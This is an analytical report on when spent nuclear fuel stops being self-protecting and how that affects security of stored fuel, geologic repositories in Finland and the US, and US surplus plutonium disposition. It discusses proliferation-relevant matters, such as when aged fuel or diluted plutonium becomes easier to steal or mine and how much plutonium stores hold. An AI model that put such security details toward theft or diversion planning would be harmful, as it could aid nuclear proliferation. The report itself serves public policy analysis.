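The half-life formula turns each estimate into a crossing age:

| Estimate | Burnup, megawatt-days per tonne | Rem per hour at 30 years | Age at 100 rem per hour |
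|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore, pressurized-water | 30,000 to 35,000 | 1,300 to 1,520 | 141 to 148 |
| Academy, pressurized-water | 33,000 | 800 | 120 |
| Academy, boiling-water | 33,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Benchmark average, pressurized-water, 1977 factors | 33,000 | 580 | 106 |
| Benchmark average, pressurized-water, 1991 factors | 33,000 | 460 | 96 |
| Benchmark average, spent MOX, 1991 and 1977 factors | 60,000 | 890 to 1,110 | 125 to 134 |

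The institutes agreed closely on what the fuel contained. Their figures for cesium-137 at 30 years had a standard deviation of about 1 percent, compared with about 15 percent for the dose rates. Most of the disagreement about dose rates therefore arose after the cesium calculation.

One cause was the way programs sort gamma rays into energy bands, which changed the result by up to 20 percent. The French company Orano got 580 rem per hour with 18 bands and 660 with 62. The choice of conversion factors changed the result by about another 20 percent. Burnup is lower at the ends of an assembly than in the middle, and assumptions about this variation changed the result by 10 to 15 percent. Most other refinements, such as modeling every fuel rod separately, changed it by less than 2 percent.

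CEA calculated that the dose rate would fall to 100 rem per hour at 100 years and concluded that self-protection is "guaranteed for about a century". That claim is too strong, because with the 1991 factors the average result falls below the threshold at 96 years and the lowest at 91, and fuel with a lower burnup would fall below it sooner.

### Checking the calculations against measurements

Programs can agree with one another and still be wrong, so the institutes also compared their results with measurements from the 1980s.

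One set of measurements came from General Electric's storage site at Morris, Illinois. Technicians there moved each assembly under water to a test stand, covered it with a diving bell and forced the water out with compressed air. They measured dose rates from four pressurized-water reactor assemblies, between 2.5 and 6.9 years after discharge, with detectors within about a foot of the fuel. Argonne and CEA modeled the experiment and calculated dose rates generally about 10 to 25 percent below the measured ones.

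Some of the radiation came from cobalt-60, which forms in a reactor from cobalt impurities in steel and nickel alloys. Argonne estimated that cobalt-60 supplied 13 percent of the dose from the assembly with zirconium alloy fuel tubes, and 33 to 42 percent from the three with stainless steel tubes. After 30 years its share would be about 1 percent. Anyone who measured a young assembly with steel tubes and applied the 30-year half-life would therefore greatly overestimate how long the dose stays above the threshold.

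The other set came from two assemblies discharged from the Turkey Point plant in Florida, measured 1.8 and 3.7 years after discharge. Eight institutes took part in the comparison. For one assembly, the calculated dose rates were on average about 30 percent too low along one line of detectors but too high along another, a foot from the assembly's surface. For the other assembly, the most detailed model gave results about 20 percent too low. Some of the measured dose rates did not match the burnup recorded along the same assemblies, so part of the error probably lies in the measurements.

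Overall, the Nuclear Energy Agency put the difference between calculation and measurement at about 30 percent in either direction. The fuel will cross the threshold 15 years later than predicted if the calculation is 30 percent too low, and 11 years sooner if it is 30 percent too high. Most of the errors were underestimates, which are safer because the fuel stays above the threshold longer than predicted.

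The comparison gives less support to dates a century away. None of the assemblies was more than seven years old, and at that age short-lived sources still supplied much of the dose. Old fuel should be easier to model because cesium supplies nearly all of its dose, but the benchmark did not test any calculation against an old assembly. It also left out boiling-water fuel, which the agency suggested testing next. Boiling-water fuel will fall below the threshold earlier, so owners will need its date first.

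### Research reactor fuel

Fuel from research reactors can lose its self-protecting status within years. Many of these reactors use elements made of thin, aluminum-clad uranium plates, with a fueled length of about 60 centimeters. An element may hold only a few hundred grams of uranium-235, so it accumulates far fewer fission products than a power reactor assembly.

Argonne published charts from which reactor operators could read the date when a spent fuel element's radiation would fall below the threshold. According to *Photon Dose Rates from Spent Fuel Assemblies with Relation to Self-Protection* (Pond and Matos, 1996), an operator needs to know how many grams of uranium-235 the element has burned, what fraction of the original amount that was, and the average power it produced per kilogram of uranium-235.

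In one calculated example, a fuel element starts with 280 grams of uranium-235 and burns 40 percent of it, or 112 grams. At the lowest power considered, its radiation stays above 100 rem per hour for at most 4 years after discharge, and at the highest, for about 7 years. If the element burns 60 percent, or 168 grams, its radiation stays above that level for about 10 years at the lowest power and 15 at the highest.

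Power determines how long the fuel spends in the reactor. Pond and Matos's formula for burnup implies that the element needs almost ten years of continuous operation to reach 40 percent burnup at the lowest power, and less than four months at the highest. At the lowest power, many of the fission products decay before the element leaves the reactor.

The half-life formula would give the wrong answer here because most of these dates fall in the years when short-lived fission products still add significantly to the radiation. It becomes useful for larger elements that stay above the threshold for decades. An element that burned twice as much uranium as the 168-gram example, at the same power and to the same percentage, would stay above the threshold for up to 30 years longer.

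The charts also show how much a revision to the calculation can matter for small fuel. In the version that Pond and Matos (1995) had presented in Paris under the same title, the first element stayed self-protecting for 6 to 9 years, and the more heavily used one for 15 to more than 20. They then changed the energy bands in their program and the matching conversion factors, which lowered every dose rate in air by 15 percent. The first element lost two years of self-protection and the second lost at least five. A loss of a few years hardly matters for an assembly that stays self-protecting for 120 years, but at the lowest power the first element lost a third of its protected time.

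When the exemption ends, nearly all the uranium-235 is still there, because its half-life is about 700 million years. The element in the first example still contains 168 grams. If the uranium is highly enriched, a store with 30 such elements would hold just over 5 kilograms of uranium-235, a formula quantity. Elements discharged at about the same time would lose the exemption at about the same time.

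### How errors show

A wrong burnup figure is hard to spot because it changes every calculated dose rate by the same percentage, at every distance and every age. If the records of an old assembly list 40,000 megawatt-days per tonne and the true figure is 33,000, the calculated date for falling below the threshold is about eight years too late. The mistake appears when someone measures the assembly, or when two assemblies with supposedly identical histories give different readings.

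Mistakes about distance can cause far larger errors. The Academy gave 6,500 rem per hour at the surface of its pressurized-water assembly and 800 at one meter. Mistaking the surface figure for the one-meter figure would put the date when the radiation falls below the threshold 90 years too late. In 2010, Durán and colleagues wrote that a study by Coates and Broadhead was generally consistent with their finding that fuel falls below 10,000 rad per hour at one meter within its first decade. Their slides give that study's result at 0.2 meters, where the dose rate stayed near 10,000 for ten years. At one meter it would be only about a fifth as high, so it would have dropped below 10,000 much earlier.

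Lloyd and colleagues measured the one-meter distance from the center of the assembly, while the Academy measured it from the surface. For a pressurized-water assembly, measuring from the surface puts the dose point about 11 centimeters farther from the center and lowers the dose rate by roughly 13 percent, equivalent to about six years of decay. The benchmark's participants also used different starting points. Pergreffi and colleagues placed their detector one meter from the center, while another participant measured from the flat side.

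The dose rate also varies with direction: the Livermore study found that one meter from the top of an assembly it is only about 10 percent of the rate one meter from the middle of the side, and one meter from the bottom it is about 22 percent. Published crossing dates use the side, where the dose rate is highest. The American rule refers to the distance "from any accessible surface". If that means every surface, the Academy's reference assembly would already have lost its exemption at age 30, when the dose rate beyond its top end would be about 80 rem per hour.

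The outdated 1977 conversion factors give dose rates that are a nearly constant 25 percent or so higher than the 1991 factors give for the same fuel. The higher rates delay the calculated date when the radiation falls below the threshold by about ten years. Readers often have to look in the reference list to find which edition a calculation used. The 1991 factors are the more cautious choice for assessing self-protection because they give the earlier date.

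Errors in an unchecked calculation may go unnoticed. Livermore's figures were a common reference for about two decades before the Argonne and CEA comparison showed how far off they might be. Measuring the dose rate can catch such errors, and it doesn't require lifting the fuel into the air. Pond and Matos calculated that the dose rate 41.2 centimeters from a research reactor element under water equals the dose rate one meter away in air. The detector has to be placed precisely, because the underwater reading changes by about 10 percent for every centimeter.

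For power reactor fuel more than 30 years old, one careful measurement of the dose rate avoids most of these problems. The owner can calculate the crossing date from that measurement and the half-life of cesium-137, without knowing the burnup, the energy bands or the operating history. At Morris, technicians took readings with each corner of the assembly turned toward the detectors, and estimated that the true dose rate was within 8 percent of the average. An error of that size would move the crossing date by less than four years.

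## Protecting spent fuel after its radiation has decayed

An owner can calculate roughly when a fuel assembly will stop being self-protecting, but in the United States nobody knows how long the assembly will stay in storage. In 2010 the federal government abandoned its plan for a repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, so power companies were left storing their spent fuel in pools and dry casks with no end date. Durán and colleagues noted that year that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed storage sites for 20 years and had extended some licenses to a total of 60 years, while its guidance suggested planning for up to 300 years.

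Power reactor fuel falls below the self-protection threshold between about 70 and 150 years after discharge, so fuel stored for 300 years would spend at least half that time without the exemption. After 300 years, little of the radiation barrier would remain. The National Academy of Sciences' reference assembly from a pressurized-water reactor gives off about 800 rem per hour at one meter when it is 30 years old. At 300 years old it would give off about 1.6 rem per hour, and a person would have to stay at that distance for nearly 12 days to receive 450 rem, a dose that kills about half the people exposed.

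### What changes below the threshold

U.S. security rules for stored fuel mainly address sabotage, an attack that damages the fuel where it is stored and spreads radioactive material. The NRC does not consider commercial spent fuel an attractive target for theft because it considers the fuel self-protecting. The NRC requires owners to keep the fuel in a protected area behind two physical barriers, one at the perimeter and one that resists penetration, such as a storage cask or a building wall.

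Durán and colleagues expected that regulators might eventually have to plan for theft as well as sabotage. As the fuel ages, the threat of sabotage declines and the threat of theft grows. Cesium-137 accounts for much of the harm saboteurs could do, and only about a thousandth of it is left after 300 years. The plutonium a thief would want has barely decayed by then.

The fuel's legal status also changes. Sorenson and Williams (2012), in *Status and Path Forward for the Department of Energy Used Fuel Disposition*, wrote that fuel below 100 rem per hour loses its exemption and that its owner must then protect it at Category 1 or 2 levels, with "a significant impact on existing licensed storage facilities." The NRC's categories do not depend on the form of the plutonium, so the strictest one applies to a single large assembly from a pressurized-water reactor or two smaller ones from boiling-water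 reactors.

A whole store can therefore move into the strictest category as soon as its first one or two assemblies cross the threshold. The weakest assemblies, usually old boiling-water fuel with low burnup, determine when this happens. If two such assemblies discharged in 1970 take 100 years to reach the threshold, their store loses the exemption in 2070, even if every other assembly there is still well above it. Durán's team calculated lower dose rates, which put the crossing at about 70 years and would move the date to 2040.

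Some sites may struggle to pay for more guards because they have no operating reactor to bring in revenue. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*, counted 26 such sites among the 80 that store waste. Much of the cost would probably fall on taxpayers. The law required the government to start taking the fuel in 1998, and courts have ordered it to compensate power companies for the extra storage. It has paid $12.2 billion and estimates it could owe up to $44 billion more, according to a House committee memo reprinted in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026).

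### When to stop counting the radiation

Durán and colleagues advised giving fuel in very long storage no credit for self-protection and basing its security on form and composition instead. Much of the stock will fall below the self-protection threshold of 100 rem per hour during storage, and that threshold may be too low to protect fuel adequately beyond the first few decades. They also wanted designers to look for "intrinsically secure" features in storage systems. The best reason to settle the question early is that such features are easier to build into a cask or a site than to add a century later.

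The drawback is that owners would pay long before the radiation had gone. If the NRC withdrew the credit but kept its categories, nearly every store in the country would move into the top category at once, including stores whose fuel still gives off thousands of rem per hour. The recommendation makes sense only if regulators also give credit for bulk and dilution. The Department of Energy's scheme does consider form, but it would solve only part of the problem, because it puts commercial spent fuel in the lowest of its four categories for being highly irradiated, which it defines by the same 100 rem per hour.

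Regulators could instead raise the category of each store when its fuel reaches the threshold, as the international recommendations provide. Owners would then pay for stronger protection only when they needed it. But a calculated date can be wrong by 10 to 15 years, and a measurement, though more accurate, is much easier to make before workers seal the assembly in a cask. To allow for errors, a regulator could require owners to start preparing when the dose rate reaches 200 rem per hour, which would give them 30 years' notice, or one half-life of cesium-137.

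Acting on the date may be harder than calculating it. By then the company that owned the reactor may no longer exist, and the officials who set the date will have been dead for decades. A reasonable compromise is to design new stores without relying on radiation for protection and, for existing stores, to set a date well before the radiation falls to the threshold.

### Guards, casks and reprocessing

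Whenever the radiation becomes too weak to protect spent fuel, other protection has to replace it. The National Academy of Sciences wanted society to strengthen the guards and engineered barriers around the fuel over time. This can be done at any site, and security planners can adapt the measures as threats change. Keeping fuel in storage also lets later governments choose between reprocessing and burial.

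But guards cost money every year, and engineered barriers age too. Sorenson and Williams described a federal program to find out whether fuel and storage equipment would stay sound beyond the 40 years that regulations then covered. The program gave high priority to corrosion of the metal containers, especially near the sea, and to hydrogen, which can make fuel tubes brittle. Researchers were studying these problems mainly for safety, but the problems also affect security, because an assembly's bulk is a reliable barrier only while the assembly holds together.

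Sorenson and Williams expected the NRC to consider the loss of the exemption in a rulemaking then under way, but the agency's rules still depend only on the weight of plutonium once the radiation has fallen below the threshold.

Reprocessing would take the plutonium out of the fuel so that reactors could use it, and the remaining waste would be of little interest to a weapon maker. However, even after spent fuel's radiation has decayed, its plutonium is still dilute and spread through heavy assemblies. Reprocessing removes those barriers too and leaves a material that people can handle directly, which is a serious flaw in a method of protecting plutonium. Lyman and Feiveson added that inspectors at a reprocessing plant have to measure and account for material in bulk, which is less reliable than watching a sealed site. Governments have also been slow to use the plutonium they separate. World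 stocks of separated plutonium have grown by more than 100 tonnes in the past two decades, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organization.

### Burial as a replacement barrier

In a mined repository, workers place sealed canisters of fuel in tunnels several hundred meters deep in stable rock. Lyman and Feiveson described plans that would keep the fuel retrievable for about a century, after which operators would fill and seal the tunnels and take down the surface buildings. From then on, anyone who wanted the fuel would have to mine for it.

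Lyman and Feiveson argued that a sealed repository makes up for the lost radiation, and they tested this idea against the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection goals. The agency assumes that turning irradiated fuel into weapon components would take one to three months, but it assumes only one to three weeks for the category in which they placed aged fuel. They thought it highly unlikely that anyone could remove old fuel from a sealed repository and finish the components in under a month. Inspectors could therefore give a sealed repository the same warning time as highly radioactive fuel.

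Unlike buried fuel, fuel stored on the surface needs ever tighter security as it ages. The advantage of burial is greatest against non-state groups, which would have trouble hiding or sustaining a mining operation. It is smaller against the government that owns the site, which can mine openly if it no longer cares what other countries think.

### The plutonium mine debate

Some critics argue that burying spent fuel leaves a problem for the future, because the plutonium will still be there after the radiation has decayed. Peterson (1996), in *Long-term safeguards for plutonium in geologic repositories*, paid particular attention to spent fuel more than 300 years old, which combines a relatively high concentration of plutonium with low radiation. He warned that mining it would create a new class of risk for future generations. A state could obtain plutonium from such a repository much faster,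 and with less money and labor, than from reactors and reprocessing plants built for the purpose. Glenn Seaborg and others used the idea of a "plutonium mine" to argue for extracting plutonium from spent fuel instead of burying the fuel.

Lyman and Feiveson replied that mining a repository would be attractive only in an extremely narrow range of circumstances. They compared it with other ways of obtaining 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for 10 to 20 weapons. Reopening the original tunnels would be a project comparable to building them. Lyman and Feiveson put the cost at more than $100 million and noted that large underground mines usually take two to five years to develop. A country with working reactors would have no reason to mine a repository, since it could take spent fuel from its reactors or storage sites.

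Others had suggested that advances in tunneling would let a state reach buried fuel in a few months for less than $10 million. Lyman and Feiveson objected that this estimate assumed success on the first attempt. The Yucca Mountain design would spread about 10,000 packages over 500 hectares, and they estimated that a single tunnel had a 2 percent chance of reaching one. A state would need about 50 attempts on average, at a total cost of some $250 million.

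That reply applies best to outsiders who do not know where the packages are. The government that owns a repository would normally have its records, and good records are also necessary for safety and inspection. For that government, the better reply is that it would have easier sources of plutonium for as long as its nuclear industry lasted.

The hardest case is a world that has given up both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. A state seeking plutonium would have no recent spent fuel to take, so it would have to mine buried fuel or start production from nothing. Lyman and Feiveson estimated that either route would cost a few hundred million dollars and take at least two years. They conceded that mining might be more efficient for a state that wanted several tonnes of plutonium a year. Burying the packages deeper or farther apart could reduce that advantage, but disposal would cost more, and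 Lyman and Feiveson were unsure that the reduction in risk would justify the added cost.

Old fuel would be easier to process because it would not need heavy shielding. But by their estimate, even a rudimentary plant for highly radioactive fuel would cost only a fraction of what it cost to obtain the fuel, so the saving would not decide whether someone separates the plutonium. Workers processing old fuel would still face neutron radiation, the danger of inhaling plutonium and the risk of an accidental chain reaction.

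### How much warning inspectors would get

Lyman and Feiveson thought that obtaining a significant quantity of plutonium from a repository would take at least several months, and that inspectors using reasonable safeguards would readily detect the work. They expected satellites to do much of the monitoring, without expensive or intrusive inspections. The amount of warning also depends on future technology. Peterson wrote that planners would have to predict the speed, noise and cost of tunneling, among other things.

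*Mining for the Bomb*, a 2022 article by Tracy and Ewing, disputes the assumption behind such estimates that recovery would require large, visible excavation. It concludes that advanced mining techniques, which earlier analysts had overlooked, would allow rapid, secret recovery of buried plutonium. If that is right, planners should not count on months of warning at every site, and the choice of rock and waste form affects security as well as safety. The finding weakens the claim that burial needs only light monitoring, but it does not favor leaving fuel on the surface, where a thief could take it without mining.

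Monitoring also has no natural end. In 1988 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency found that spent fuel never becomes "practicably irrecoverable," even after a repository closes, and recommended that inspection continue. Baldwin, Haddal and Finch explained in *Containment and Surveillance as a Primary Approach for Safeguarding Geological Repositories* that once the fuel is underground, inspectors can no longer rely on accounting for the material itself and have to show instead that nobody has opened the site.

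*Long-term retrievability and safeguards for immobilized weapons plutonium in geologic storage*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that the need for safeguards would last more than 200,000 years. By then only about 0.3 percent of the original plutonium-239 would remain. No institution can promise to watch a site for that long. Lyman and Feiveson still considered permanent monitoring a reasonable demand, since watching a few known sites is much easier than proving that nobody anywhere is producing plutonium in secret. Burial also gives better protection if inspections stop, because hundreds of meters of rock would still cover the fuel, while fuel on the surface would have only its casks.

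### Finland and Sweden

In October 2026 Finland granted the world's first operating license for a spent fuel repository. The company Posiva built the repository, Onkalo, on the island of Olkiluoto, next to one of the country's two nuclear power plants. Posiva will seal the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 meters down in the bedrock, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

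Posiva's license covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Each canister would hold about 2 tonnes of uranium and, at the usual concentration of about 1 percent, some 20 kilograms of plutonium. Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year until the 2120s. It will then fill and close the tunnels, and the state will become responsible for the fuel. The license requires Posiva to preserve the essential records for the state.

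Olkiluoto's first reactor started in 1978, so the plant's oldest fuel will be about 140 years old when the repository closes. By then its radiation will probably have fallen below the self-protection threshold, but the rock will already be protecting the fuel.

Posiva cannot begin disposal until the Finnish regulator completes a final inspection, and the company has given no starting date. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) predicts that disposal will start in the first half of 2027, but this date is best treated as a guess. It also reports that Sweden broke ground on its own repository at Forsmark in January 2025.

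### The American deadlock

The United States had a plan much earlier. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for disposal and charged users of nuclear electricity a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to pay for it. Congress approved Yucca Mountain in 2002, and the Department of Energy applied for a license in 2008. Two years later the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application, for policy rather than technical reasons, according to the House committee memo.

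A federal court made the NRC resume its review in 2013. In 2015 the agency found that the application met its requirements, including protection of public health for a million years. But about 300 objections from opponents were still unresolved, and Congress has not funded the work needed to answer them. Another court decision stopped the fee, because the government no longer had a plan to pay for. The fund held $51 billion in September 2025. By the memo's count, more than 99,000 tons of commercial spent fuel have accumulated at 75 sites. About 2,000 tons are added each year.

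In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host what it calls Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses. These would combine enrichment, fuel manufacture, reprocessing and waste disposal, so a state that accepted the waste would also get the industry. On July 27 Northey and Camacho (2026), in *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*, reported that the White House was circulating legislative principles. The White House wanted Congress to let the department work with states willing to store the waste, and to stop treating Yucca Mountain as the only possible repository. President Trump also wants to quadruple nuclear power production over 25 years, which would produce much more waste.

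The next day the department named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts. BNN Bloomberg's *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste* (2026) reported that the five had agreed to take waste from around the country in exchange for federal help with nuclear development. According to the House memo, however, the states signed memoranda expressing only a shared intention to keep exploring the idea. West Virginia signed one in September.

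The proposals have support from both parties. *Congress welcomes Trump's nuclear waste plan* (Acharya, 2026) quoted Mike Levin, a California Democrat who co-chairs a House caucus on spent fuel, as saying the plan went in the "right direction." *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) reported that in August Nevada's two Democratic senators planned to introduce a bill to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently. This would remove the only American site that has passed a technical review, with no replacement ready.

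In *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*, Patel (2026) reported on December 3 that the department had chosen those three states to begin drafting host agreements. The campuses combine disposal and reprocessing, which would affect the protection of plutonium in opposite ways. Disposal would put the fuel behind rock, while reprocessing would first separate its plutonium, which would then need the strictest guarding.

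Even with a quick agreement, the fuel would stay on the surface for decades. Finland took more than 40 years to go from first preparations to an operating license. If the United States took as long from 2026, it would license a repository in the late 2060s, when boiling-water fuel from the early 1970s will be close to the threshold. Burying the rest of the stock would take decades more, and many storage sites will therefore probably need stronger protection before their fuel can leave.

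## Disposing of plutonium without a radiation barrier

In 2000 the United States planned to surround 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium with fission products, either by using it as reactor fuel or by sealing it inside radioactive glass. The Department of Energy dropped the glass option in 2002 and the reactor fuel option in 2018. It replaced both with a plan to mix the plutonium with an inert material and bury it in salt, which would give it no radiation barrier. In 2025 President Trump halted most of that program so that private companies could turn some of the plutonium into fuel for new kinds of reactors.

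### The end of immobilization and MOX

The department gave up can-in-canister largely because of cost, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Final Report of the Plutonium Disposition Red Team* (2015). The energy secretary had asked the team of 18 experts to compare the remaining options. The Savannah River plant that turned waste into glass would have needed expensive security before it could handle plutonium, and the site lacked enough highly radioactive waste to surround all the cans. The department considered doing part of the work at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, but judged that highly impractical.

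All 34 tonnes then had to be made into MOX fuel. The United States and Russia amended their agreement in 2010 to require this, and Russia gained the option of burning its share in fast reactors.

Congress had set deadlines in a 2002 law. The department was to make a tonne of MOX fuel by the end of 2009 and 34 tonnes by the start of 2019, or pay South Carolina up to $100 million a year. In 2016 the plant was still unfinished and no power company had formally agreed to take the fuel, according to the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Energy's Plans for Disposal of Surplus Plutonium* (2020). (The National Academies are the umbrella body of the National Academy of Sciences.)

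The fuel had worked reasonably well in a trial. A French plant made four test assemblies from American weapons plutonium, and the Catawba power plant began running them in 2005. Problems appeared, but the Oak Ridge team traced them to the design of the assemblies, not to the fuel pellets.

Funding was the larger problem. The project needed $632 million in fiscal year 2015 and received $345 million. The team estimated that at about that level, only roughly $100 million a year went into building the plant and the rest covered fixed costs. The contractor, MOX Services, reported that the plant was 65 percent complete, but federal staff at the site disputed this. The team thought the whole MOX program would need $700 million to $800 million a year and up to 15 more years of construction.

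Three studies had already compared the remaining costs of MOX and dilution, in 2014 dollars. A department working group estimated $18.6 billion for MOX and $8.2 billion for dilution. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center, added more for risk and estimated $27.2 billion and $13.1 billion. High Bridge Associates, hired by the board of MOX Services, found almost no difference, at $20.6 billion and $20.0 billion. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's team objected that High Bridge had assigned the risks of a complicated new plant to dilution, which relies on simple mixing in existing buildings. The team concluded that even the highest likely cost of dilution would be below the lowest likely cost of MOX, provided that New Mexico cooperated and dilution satisfied the agreement with Russia.

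The Obama administration proposed ending construction in its 2017 budget request, and the Trump administration did the same for 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Energy Secretary Rick Perry canceled the plant in May 2018. A 2018 estimate put the cost of diluting and burying 34 tonnes at $18.2 billion, including inflation. The National Academies noted that this was less than half the figure for MOX.

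### How dilution is meant to protect plutonium

*Surplus Plutonium Disposition Program* (McAlhany, Shrader and Callahan, 2018) described the process for the department. Los Alamos takes apart the plutonium cores of dismantled weapons, called pits, and converts the metal to oxide powder. Workers at Savannah River then mix the powder with an adulterant until the mixture is less than 10 percent plutonium by weight. They pack the mixture into drums for burial at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP).

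WIPP is a mine about 650 meters deep in a salt bed in southeastern New Mexico. It is the only deep repository for nuclear waste operating in the United States, and it accepts only plutonium-bearing waste from defense work, most of it contaminated clothing, tools and debris. Salt flows slowly under pressure, so it will close in around the drums after WIPP shuts.

The plan relies on two barriers in place of radiation. The adulterant, whose composition is secret, is a chemical barrier, because anyone who wanted the plutonium would have to separate it from the mixture. The salt is a physical barrier. The department told the National Academies that meeting the intent of the agreement with Russia would take both dilution and deep burial.

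Judged only by its own properties, the mixture is much less resistant to theft and use in weapons than spent fuel. Its plutonium is nearly ten times as concentrated and remains weapons-grade. The mixture also emits too little penetrating radiation to endanger a thief or require remote handling.

Burying diluted plutonium would also change what WIPP holds. An ordinary drum there contains about 14 grams of plutonium-239 on average, while a drum of the diluted material would contain about 300. Burying all 48.2 tonnes that the department had considered for dilution would require about 160,000 such drums, which would hold 85 percent of the plutonium-239 in the repository. In 2002, Senator Pete Domenici, who had helped bring WIPP to New Mexico, wrote that weapons material "can never be simply diluted in order to comply with criteria for WIPP disposal."

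Before material goes to WIPP as waste, the department stops tracking it under the rules for weapons material, a step it calls terminating safeguards. The department grades material by how attractive it would be to a weapon maker, and most of the waste at WIPP is in the lowest grade, E. The diluted plutonium would be in grade D, so officials would have to give special approval to terminate safeguards and, for larger quantities, would first have to analyze the risk of theft.

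### The argument that the standard need not be met

While planning the change, the department said that burying diluted plutonium would give protection from theft and reuse "akin to that afforded by the Spent Fuel Standard". The Oak Ridge National Laboratory team agreed. It accepted that the Academy had counted only the material's intrinsic properties, but argued that circumstances had changed since 1994. Russia's nuclear material was more secure, and policymakers worried less about the governments that owned plutonium than about other states and non-state groups. Physical protection had improved, especially after the attacks of September 2001, and experts had revised their view of some barriers, including the self-protection of highly radioactive waste. The team therefore wanted to give guards, inspections and the disposal site as much credit as the standard's own barriers.

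Part of this argument is sound. The Academy's 2000 panel rated the radiation hazard to thieves only "moderate", and a sealed mine would probably delay thieves longer than a radiation dose that takes weeks to kill them. Unlike a vault, the mine would still give some protection if the guards left. But the panel gave more weight to dilution and to the difficulty of separating the plutonium on site, and the diluted material is worse than spent fuel on dilution and probably on separation. Counting guards toward the standard also revives the objection that pure plutonium would pass if its vault were strong enough.

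Another weakness is that the salt offers no protection until the drums are underground. The department planned to finish emplacement in 2049, but the US Army Corps of Engineers thought 2056 was more likely. Until then, some of the plutonium would be in storage or in transit, and its protection would depend on guards and procedures.

The team also relied on experience that was more limited than it first appeared. It said dilution had already been demonstrated during the cleanup of Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado. Officials at first told the 2020 committee that 4.8 tonnes of diluted plutonium had gone to WIPP, then explained that most of it was not comparable to the planned material. The committee could identify only 61 kilograms that were. Savannah River had diluted another 52 kilograms by September 2019 but shipped none of it, the National Academies reported. Los Alamos had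 never made more than 242 kilograms of oxide in a year, and the plan required about 1,500 a year.

The 2020 National Academies committee considered the plan technically viable if the department dealt with these problems, but it rejected the claim of equivalence. It found that options relying on chemical barriers alone, including dilution, do not meet the spent fuel standard. It also found that burial adds less protection than the department had suggested, because federal rules require the department to show that people could remove the waste from WIPP after closure. The department had told its regulator that removal would be technically feasible at any time in the next 10,000 years, while also presenting burial as the barrier that would keep people from recovering the plutonium.

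Burial still has value even if removal is feasible, because removal may be slow or easy to detect. Much of that value depends on monitoring. There were no plans for underground sensors at WIPP after closure, and the committee warned that another state or a non-state group with enough mining skill might remove drums unnoticed. It also thought the usual procedures for WIPP waste might be inadequate for this material. The committee could assess security only to a limited extent, because the full committee had no access to classified information and the department had not finished its security assessments. It asked Congress to require regular independent reviews.

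### Irreversibility and the agreement with Russia

Dilution is weakest against reuse by the government that owns the plutonium, because it leaves the isotopic composition unchanged. The 2000 panel thought isotopic composition was one of the most useful barriers to such reuse. The 2010 agreement required irradiation to leave at least one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, so that the plutonium would no longer be weapons-grade. The United States could dig up the diluted plutonium, purify it and use it in existing weapon designs. It might have little reason to do so, since it already has a large arsenal, but the standard was also meant to reassure other countries.

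Russia made this complaint in April 2016, when President Putin said that the American method would let the United States recover the plutonium and return it to weapons. Russia suspended the agreement that October.

The Oak Ridge team had been more hopeful the year before. It noted that the agreement allowed other disposal methods if both countries approved them in writing, and that the United States had already accommodated Russia's wish to use fast reactors. Russia had also accepted immobilization in 2000, even though it left the plutonium weapons-grade. That precedent was imperfect, because the immobilization method, can-in-canister, was designed to have a radiation barrier, which dilution lacks. The team conceded that Russia's decision would be as much political as technical.

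By 2020 Russia still had not approved dilution, and the department no longer cited the agreement as a reason for its program. The committee thought a renegotiated agreement would help the program survive three decades of changing budgets and clarify whether international inspectors would monitor the plutonium. Negotiators never reached one, and in October 2025 President Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia from the original agreement.

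Since then, the United States has had no Russian objection to overcome, but it also cannot influence Russia's conduct by honoring the agreement. Neither country has to show the other, or international inspectors, that it has disposed of its 34 tonnes. The spent fuel standard is still a useful measure of risk, but the treaty no longer supports it.

### How much plutonium is at issue

Reports on the American surplus give totals from 19.7 to more than 60 tonnes because they count different things.

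| Tonnes | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| More than 60 | All the plutonium the United States has declared surplus, including some already buried or in used fuel |
| 48.2 | The most the department considered diluting: 42.2 tonnes under its weapons agency and 6 under its cleanup office |
| 40 | The 34 tonnes in the Russian agreement plus the cleanup office's 6 |
| 34 | The American share under the agreement: 26.2 tonnes in pits and 7.8 in other forms |
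| 25 | The amount a department memo recommended giving to the nuclear industry in July 2025 |
| 19.7 | The amount the department offered to companies in October 2025 |

E&E News' *DOE chooses companies for possible use of plutonium to fuel nuclear reactors* reported the 25-tonne recommendation, which the department did not adopt in its request for proposals. The current dispute concerns 19.7 tonnes, about half of what the two dilution programs were to bury. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy in negotiations with five companies over surplus plutonium* (2026) shows that this figure matches the "nearly 20" in the department's later statements. Clements, Lyman and von Hippel (2013) quoted President Obama's estimate that the two countries' combined 68 tonnes were enough for about 17,000 weapons. That estimate implies 4 kilograms per weapon, so 19.7 tonnes would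 be enough for nearly 5,000.

### Surplus plutonium as reactor fuel

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14302, which told the Department of Energy to stop diluting and burying surplus plutonium, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to offer the plutonium to industry instead. On October 21, the department asked for applications with detailed plans for recycling the material and processing it into fuel for American reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo selected for US surplus plutonium programme*.

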